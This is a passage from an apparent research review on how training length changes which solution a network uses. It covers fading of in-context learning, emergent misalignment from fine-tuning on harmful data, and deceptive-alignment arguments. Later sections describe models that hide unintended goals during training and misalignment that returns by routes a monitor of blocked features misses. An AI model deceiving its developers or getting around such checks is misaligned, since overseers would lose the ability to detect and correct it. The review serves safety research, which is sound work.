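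Part of the cause was a set of attention heads that copied the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the correct name's logit rose relative to the wrong name's by 0.80 in the 160-million-parameter model, 0.29 in the 410-million one and 0.38 in the 1-billion one. In the finished models, another head lowers the repeated name's logit. At the low point of the smallest model, that head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name. Copying the head's final weights into the early checkpoints of the three models recovered 35 to 68% of the improvement that training eventually brought.

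The recovery seems to come more from stronger support for the correct name than from weaker support for the wrong one. Scrambling the smallest model's representation of the first "John" raised the correct name's advantage by 2.15 at the low point and by 2.08 at the end of training, so the first mention still favoured the wrong answer almost as strongly in the finished model. This intervention affects everything the model computes from that position, so it does not isolate the copying heads.

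The experiment gives causal evidence of displacement, since one mechanism caused the wrong answer and a later one overrode it. It also shows that performance on a task can get worse over billions of tokens while the overall loss improves. It does not show transience, because the model performed at chance before the dip and so had no ability to lose.

### Repeated text damages copying

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained language models on text that favoured memorisation. Each model's training data had 100 billion tokens, most of them unique and the rest many repeats of a small sample. In one case, a model with 800 million parameters performed only about as well as one half its size when 0.1% of the data was repeated 100 times, so that repeats made up a tenth of all tokens.

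To test copying, they measured the loss on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel repeated 11 times. When 3% of the training data was repeated the most harmful number of times, copying fell to the level of a model with a third as many parameters, while general performance on unseen text fell only to that of a model about 13% smaller. The heads' attention to earlier matching tokens, a measure of induction, also fell more than general performance.

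A one-layer model trained on unique text gave the correct ending more than 97% probability after "Pot" in one of the later mentions of the Potters, while a model trained with repeated data gave it less than 4%. When a two-layer model was trained with the most harmful number of repeats, further copies of the paragraph did not lower its loss at all. Hernandez and colleagues thought that a head storing simple word associations had replaced the induction head in this model, but could not tell whether the induction head was less active or other heads were interfering with it.

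They suggest a reason why such a small sample can do so much harm. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and one half that size has about 2.2. If the larger model memorises the repeated tenth of its data perfectly but performs like the smaller one on the rest, its average loss is

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98,

which is slightly below 2.0. Memorising can therefore lower the training loss even if it costs the model half of its effective size. With very few repeats, the model cannot memorise the sample. With very many repeats of a tiny sample, memorising takes little capacity. The damage is greatest in between.

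These results are an early sign that memorising can displace a general mechanism in a language model. But the copying tests compare models trained on different data, and do not track copying over a single run. Hernandez and colleagues did see general performance worsen temporarily within some runs when 90% of the tokens were repeats. The loss on unseen text fell, rose in the middle of training as the loss on the repeated text approached zero, and then fell again. This is a form of overfitting, and it occurred with far more repetition than ordinary pretraining data contain.

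### No report of fading in ordinary pretraining

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published report of general in-context learning fading in a large language model while the training loss still falls, either in ordinary pretraining or in very long training.

The Pythia results give some evidence against fading within 300 billion tokens. Yin and Steinhardt found that accuracy rose in every Pythia model they followed, including one with 70 million parameters. That model processed about 4,300 tokens per parameter, compared with 25 for the largest Pythia model. However, eight checkpoints per model could miss a temporary decline.

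The closest result to a loss of in-context learning is in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025), which followed Qwen2.5-7B as further training extended its context from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. Performance peaked early, declined slightly and then stabilised. Every prompt contained two examples, but mainly to make the model follow the instructions, so the decline could instead reflect changes in retrieval, reasoning or the handling of long texts.

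A small decline is weak evidence that a model has lost an ability. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that test scores often reverse direction, even late in training, and that combining several checkpoints reduces these reversals. Internal measures can also fall without any loss of ability. In *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025), the number of dimensions that models used to carry an answer rose and then fell to a stable level as in-context learning developed.

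### Why the effect may be absent or hidden

In-context learning might not fade in models trained on ordinary text, because most passages occur only once or a few times. If language models memorise as diffusion models do, that may be too few to reach the crossover. But larger models memorise faster, so a few repeats may matter more for them. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated their results to models with hundreds of billions of parameters and predicted noticeable damage from text that occurs only twice. They assumed training would still cover only 100 billion tokens, and expected less damage from longer training.

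The other property is the large number of rare words and names. A model cannot have memorised the name of a new novel's main character, but it can copy the name from the first page. However well the model has memorised common phrases, rare words and names leave some loss that only the context can reduce, so training continues to support the circuits that use the context. This fits the finding that in-context learning on Omniglot declined less steeply when character frequencies resembled those of words.

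If fading happens, overlapping circuits could hide it. As induction heads weaken, function-vector heads may improve enough to raise the average score. A model could also stop using the context for facts it has memorised but keep using it for new ones. A test of mostly new items would not detect this.

Researchers can also miss changes that happen between checkpoints. The Pythia series has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, when the loss on artificial bigram text was still rising. Dahiya and Blondin needed a separately trained model with checkpoints every 50 steps to locate the dip in name prediction precisely. Closely spaced checkpoints would help researchers detect short declines, but not a crossover that comes after training has ended, as in the first Omniglot runs.

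### What a decisive test would measure

A decisive test would recreate the choice between copying and memorising inside an open training run. Experimenters could add short passages that define and then use invented words. Each word would always have the same meaning, so the model could either copy the meaning from the passage or recall it from its weights. Different groups of words would appear 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times. In a control run, the same words would get new meanings in every passage, so memorising the meanings would not help.

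At every checkpoint, the experimenters would test the model on words it has never seen and on familiar words from the added passages. The results would show whether the model has lost the general ability to use context or has only stopped using it for familiar words.

| Test | Context still wins | Memory outvotes the context on familiar words | In-context learning fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| New word, defined in the prompt | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy falls |
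| Familiar word, with a new definition in the prompt | Answers follow the new definition | Answers follow the stored meaning | Answers follow the stored meaning |
| Familiar word, without a definition | Accuracy may rise | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises |

A fall in performance on new words could be caused by arbitrary logits that the model produces from memory. To rule this out, the experimenters would give the same new word two different definitions and measure how much the logits change. They would also remove the induction and function-vector heads at several checkpoints to test whether one mechanism had replaced the other.

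The test needs enough prompts to detect a gradual decline. An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 prompts, as in the OLMo translation experiment, and 0.5 points with 10,000. A decline should count as transience only if it continues over several checkpoints while the training loss still falls, recurs with different random seeds, and is absent from the control run. Part of the run should continue at a constant learning rate, so that a late switch remains possible.

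## What it means for safety when training stops early

Developers usually test a model for dangerous behaviour near the end of training. If the model still relies on a fast-learned solution at that point, the results may not hold after more training. This argument has four steps, some with much better evidence than others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training stops before the network has settled on a solution | Common practice for large language models |
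| The network still uses a solution that longer training would replace | Strong in small networks, limited to particular mechanisms in large language models |
| The later solution is less safe, although both do well on the training task | Some, from models trained further on harmful data |
| More training causes the switch | Seen in small networks and partly in further training of language models, but not in the main training run of a frontier model |

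Developers normally set the length of a large training run in advance to fit a budget, and the loss is usually still falling when the run ends. In the opening toy example with two loss curves, a model tested at step 200 would rely on the fast solution, while a successor trained for 400 steps would rely on the slow one. The two models could give different results on the same safety test even with the same design and data.

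More training can also mean *fine-tuning*, in which developers further train a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset. Fine-tuning changes the loss, so it can change which solution is preferred. A switch during fine-tuning therefore does not show that a longer original run would have ended the same way. To show that a frontier model moved from a safe to an unsafe solution because of differences in learning speed, researchers would need checkpoints that capture the switch while the training loss was still falling. No published result appears to provide such checkpoints.

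### What a shorter run keeps and what it misses

Stopping early can make a model safer or less capable, depending on which solution it learns first. Stopping early preserves in-context learning on Omniglot and prevents diffusion models from copying their training images. In grokking, it leaves a network that has memorised its training data but fails on new inputs.

Stopping training before grokking may limit a network less than it seems to. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studies transformers that answer questions by combining facts. To say where a film's director was born, for example, a network must first identify the director. The study checked the networks' intermediate layers for this linking fact and found that networks followed the same reasoning path whether or not they had grokked. They answered the training questions nearly perfectly after about 100,000 steps, and further training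 gradually connected more of the memorised facts to the existing circuit. A network stopped before this further training would already have the general method but could apply it to fewer facts.

### Narrow and general misalignment

The closest evidence for language models comes from *emergent misalignment*. A model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one area, such as code with hidden security flaws, also starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The training examples would also fit a narrower solution, in which the model behaves badly only in that area.

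Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) compared narrow and general misalignment in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice from other areas did not produce a useful narrow solution. The model was still broadly misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad advice. General misalignment disappeared only when they diluted the bad advice 1:12, but by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

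Adding a penalty on *KL divergence*, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from those of the original chat model, produced the narrow solution. The penalty applied only to examples from areas other than medicine. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

The general solution reached a lower loss on the medical training data with a smaller change in the weights. It was also more stable, since adding noise to the fine-tuned weights raised the narrow solution's loss faster at every noise level. These results held for two sizes of LoRA adapter and for a single trained vector added to the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, the models became generally misaligned.

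In the terms used for small networks, the general solution is the asymptotically preferred one under the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The penalty gives the narrow solution a lower total loss, and removing it makes the general solution preferred again. The return to general misalignment shows that continued training can undo a safety measure that worked while it was in place. This return isn't a crossover in the usual sense, because the training objective changed partway through.

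Surprisingly, a model does better on medical examples by being misaligned everywhere. One of the researchers suggests that this is because a narrow solution has to recognise medical questions, and cross-entropy penalises occasional failures heavily. Suppose the general solution gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6 on every medical question, for a loss of 0.51. A narrow solution gives it 0.8 on 90% of the questions but 0.01 on the 10% it fails to recognise. The narrow solution gives the bad answer a higher average probability, 0.72, but its loss is also higher, at 0.66. A commenter objected that language models recognise medical questions easily, so such failures should be rare. The researchers had not yet measured how often they occur.

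The amount of data also mattered, as it does for memorisation. Repeated training on about 4 examples with the small adapter, or 15 to 25 with the larger one, produced a narrow solution without any penalty. With so few examples, the model may simply memorise them. However, these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

### Replications and a challenge

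In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide a partial independent check. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules. If a narrow solution were easy to reach, one of these schedules might have led to it, but no run was clearly better aligned than another run with a similar or higher training loss. The result supports the claim about the default outcome, but it does not test the reversal because they did not add a KL penalty or start from a narrow solution.

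Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a KL penalty as a practical defence. Applied to the fine-tuning data itself, the penalty blocked both the narrow and the general behaviour. It also hindered learning on a harmless arithmetic task that required the model to depart from its usual behaviour. They got the best overall results by mixing in ordinary examples that a misaligned model predicts much worse than an aligned one does. They call the penalty fragile, citing later work by Soligo and colleagues in which a little training without it was enough for misalignment to spread.

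Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that there is one general solution. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the average fine-tuning prompt in the original model's internal representation. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because they averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from the layer with the strongest correlation.

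Their comparison of datasets is stronger evidence against the idea. Earlier work had found that misaligned models share a direction in their internal activity. Li and colleagues confirmed this for models trained on similar datasets. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. "General" misalignment may therefore be several solutions, each of which spreads to prompts that resemble its training data.

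### Misalignment that appears late in fine-tuning

Comparing narrow and general solutions shows which one training prefers, but not which one a model learns first. To study the order, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) saved checkpoints during fine-tuning in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They trained 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code for about 40 steps, and trained a control version of each on secure code. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if it scored significantly worse than its control on 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about how to respond to betrayal.

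Only two of the 12 models were misaligned with both random seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others were misaligned with one seed. For each misaligned run, the table shows the last checkpoint without significant misalignment and how much of the coding task the model had learned by then.

| Model | Seed | Last safe step | Task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93% |
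| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87% |

In five of the seven runs, stopping early would have kept at least 90% of the task performance and avoided the misalignment. This is consistent with the model learning the narrow solution first and later moving to the general one. But Schreiber and Goldstein did not trace any circuits, and the models still wrote insecure code after they became misaligned, so the general solution may have built on the narrow one.

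Misalignment could also have grown gradually from the start and become statistically significant only later. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that misalignment usually rose steadily as the training loss fell, with no sign that the model finished learning the task first. They trained mostly on harmful advice, which is closer to the test questions than code is, so the two studies may describe different cases.

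Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. No checkpoint avoided misalignment while keeping 90% of the task performance. The test sentences include questions about human safety, so part of the measured misalignment may just be the reckless advice the models were trained to give.

### Whether training favours deceptive goals

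An older debate concerns *deceptive alignment*, which nobody can measure in the same way. A deceptively aligned model has goals that its developers did not intend, and it behaves well during training so that training does not change those goals. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) argues that this is the default outcome of machine learning. He considers both *high path dependence*, where similar training runs can produce very different models depending on what each learns early, and *low path dependence*, where they all reach essentially the same solution.

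Under high path dependence, the order of learning matters. A model first learns rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as moving right in a game where the coin is always on the right. If these become accurate before the model understands that it is in training, deception offers no advantage. Hubinger considers this order unlikely, because each correction to the goal improves performance less than the last, while learning about the world keeps improving it. The model would then understand what its developers want before its own goals matched their wishes. Gradient descent could get the model to act on this understanding by making its rough goals long-term, since a model that wants coins in the future has a reason to do what training rewards now. Giving the model an accurate commitment to the developers' wishes would take many more small corrections.

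On this account, deceptive goals appear late, after the model has learned about its own training. Stopping training before then would prevent them, but a later, longer run could still produce them.

Under low path dependence, Hubinger asks which solution is simplest. Simplicity favours deception, because a deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, while an aligned one must specify the intended goal, which may be complicated. Speed of computation counts against deception, because a deceptive model has to work out what training rewards before it can act. One objection to the simplicity argument is that a deceptive model must also represent the intended goal in order to imitate it. An aligned model needs the same information plus a way to point to it, so the deceptive model may be only slightly simpler. Hubinger replies in effect that the right pointer is difficult to specify.

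He also guesses that pretraining alone would not make a language model deceptive, because predicting text is a simple objective. He is less confident about later training on human feedback, where the intended goal is more complex.

The following estimates of the risk differ widely, and none comes from an experiment. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers standard training of a goal-directed model that is somewhat above human level and aware of its situation. He gives a subjective probability of about 25% that this would produce a model that performs well largely as a strategy for gaining power. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that such a model would need four properties, including goal-directed behaviour. The two speakers in *A dialogue on deceptive alignment risks* give 0.1–1% and 40%. Modest disagreements about the probability of each condition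 can produce gaps this large. If deception required four independent conditions, each with a probability of 30%, its probability would be 0.8%. At 70% each, it would be 24%.

Hubinger cites grokking as evidence for low path dependence, because the network eventually finds the exact rule regardless of what it learned first. Later results are mixed. Near the thresholds found by Nguyen and Reddy and by Gibson and colleagues, networks that differed only in their random seeds used different solutions for long periods. Varma and colleagues found that a network's starting point affected its final solution. The fine-tuning experiments of Turner, Soligo and colleagues fit low path dependence better. Adding the KL penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually made its misalignment narrow, and removing the penalty from a narrowly misaligned model made its misalignment general. Even if every run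 would eventually reach the same solution, the one a network is using when training stops early can still depend on the path it took.

### Testing several checkpoints

The simplest safeguard is to run safety tests on several checkpoints instead of only the last. If harmful behaviour is rising towards the end of training, the developer can stop earlier or investigate before starting a longer run. Schreiber and Goldstein's results show that no fixed stopping point would be reliable. The last safe step ranged from 8 to 36 across models, and for Qwen3-235B it was 24 with one seed and 12 with another.

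Fine-tuning on insecure code also made some models less truthful. Only five of the 15 runs with either problem had both, so one kind of test isn't enough either. In most of the earliest cases, significant loss of truthfulness began by step 20, but in one DeepSeek run the last safe checkpoint was at step 3, when the model had learned just 6% of the task.

A model can also have learned a solution that does not yet show in its answers to ordinary questions. In experiments by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, some models trained with a weak KL penalty gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but did so when the researchers scaled up the change that fine-tuning had made to the weights. Schreiber and Goldstein found a related problem using adversarial prompts, which are designed to provoke harmful answers. The early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B responded to them much like the fully trained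 one, while the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 responded like its control. Developers could therefore test a checkpoint that passes ordinary tests by scaling up the weight change and by using adversarial prompts.

Some developers who fine-tune through a company's interface cannot save checkpoints. As an alternative, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the measured misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. A lower learning rate also changes the weights less in total, so the effect may be much the same as stopping early.

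Checkpoint tests can detect only changes that begin before training ends. They would also miss the deceptive model that Hubinger describes, since it would behave exactly like an aligned one throughout training.

### Training small models for longer

Developers could study what might happen after the end of a planned run by training smaller versions of the model on the same kind of data for many times as long. If the small models lose an ability or develop a harmful behaviour, the developers would know what to look for in the large one.

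The main difficulty is predicting when the large model would switch. Larger networks often learn both solutions faster, but not by the same factor, and the measured effects of size differ widely between experiments. Some changes may not occur in small models. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, training on insecure code produced consistent emergent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Other harmful datasets have produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion, so a small model can give useful evidence on one dataset and fail to show the problem on another.

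Each test also needs several random seeds. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that small differences in training can switch individual seeds of a 12,000-parameter network between grokking and not grokking. If one run in five switches, there is a 51% chance that three runs will include no switch, and it takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

### Watching circuits as well as loss

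The training loss may fall smoothly while a model changes how it works. Measuring internal circuits could reveal a new solution before it controls the model's answers. Nanda and colleagues did this for grokking on modular addition, but they knew exactly which computation to look for. Researchers would rarely know this for harmful behaviour in a language model.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, compared a model before and after it became misaligned and found 20 internal features that could both cause and reduce the harmful behaviour. They then fine-tuned the original model on bad financial advice, with a penalty that discouraged changes to this fixed set of features in the harmful direction. A strong penalty reduced the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 40% to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Across six kinds of harmful training data, a somewhat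 weaker penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average and made only a few more answers incoherent.

These results came from one pass through the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. It also returned when they froze the later layers, so it did not depend on those layers learning to bypass the blocked features. Restoring the original model's activity at the blocked layer removed the misalignment. They then found other features in the same layer that could steer the model towards harmful answers, and blocking both sets kept misalignment lower.

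In this experiment, the blocked features would have looked safe while the model became misaligned through other features. Monitoring therefore has to include a new search for relevant features at later checkpoints. It also has to cover different kinds of training data, because the direction that marks misalignment after training on medical advice may be unrelated to the one that marks it after training on insecure code.
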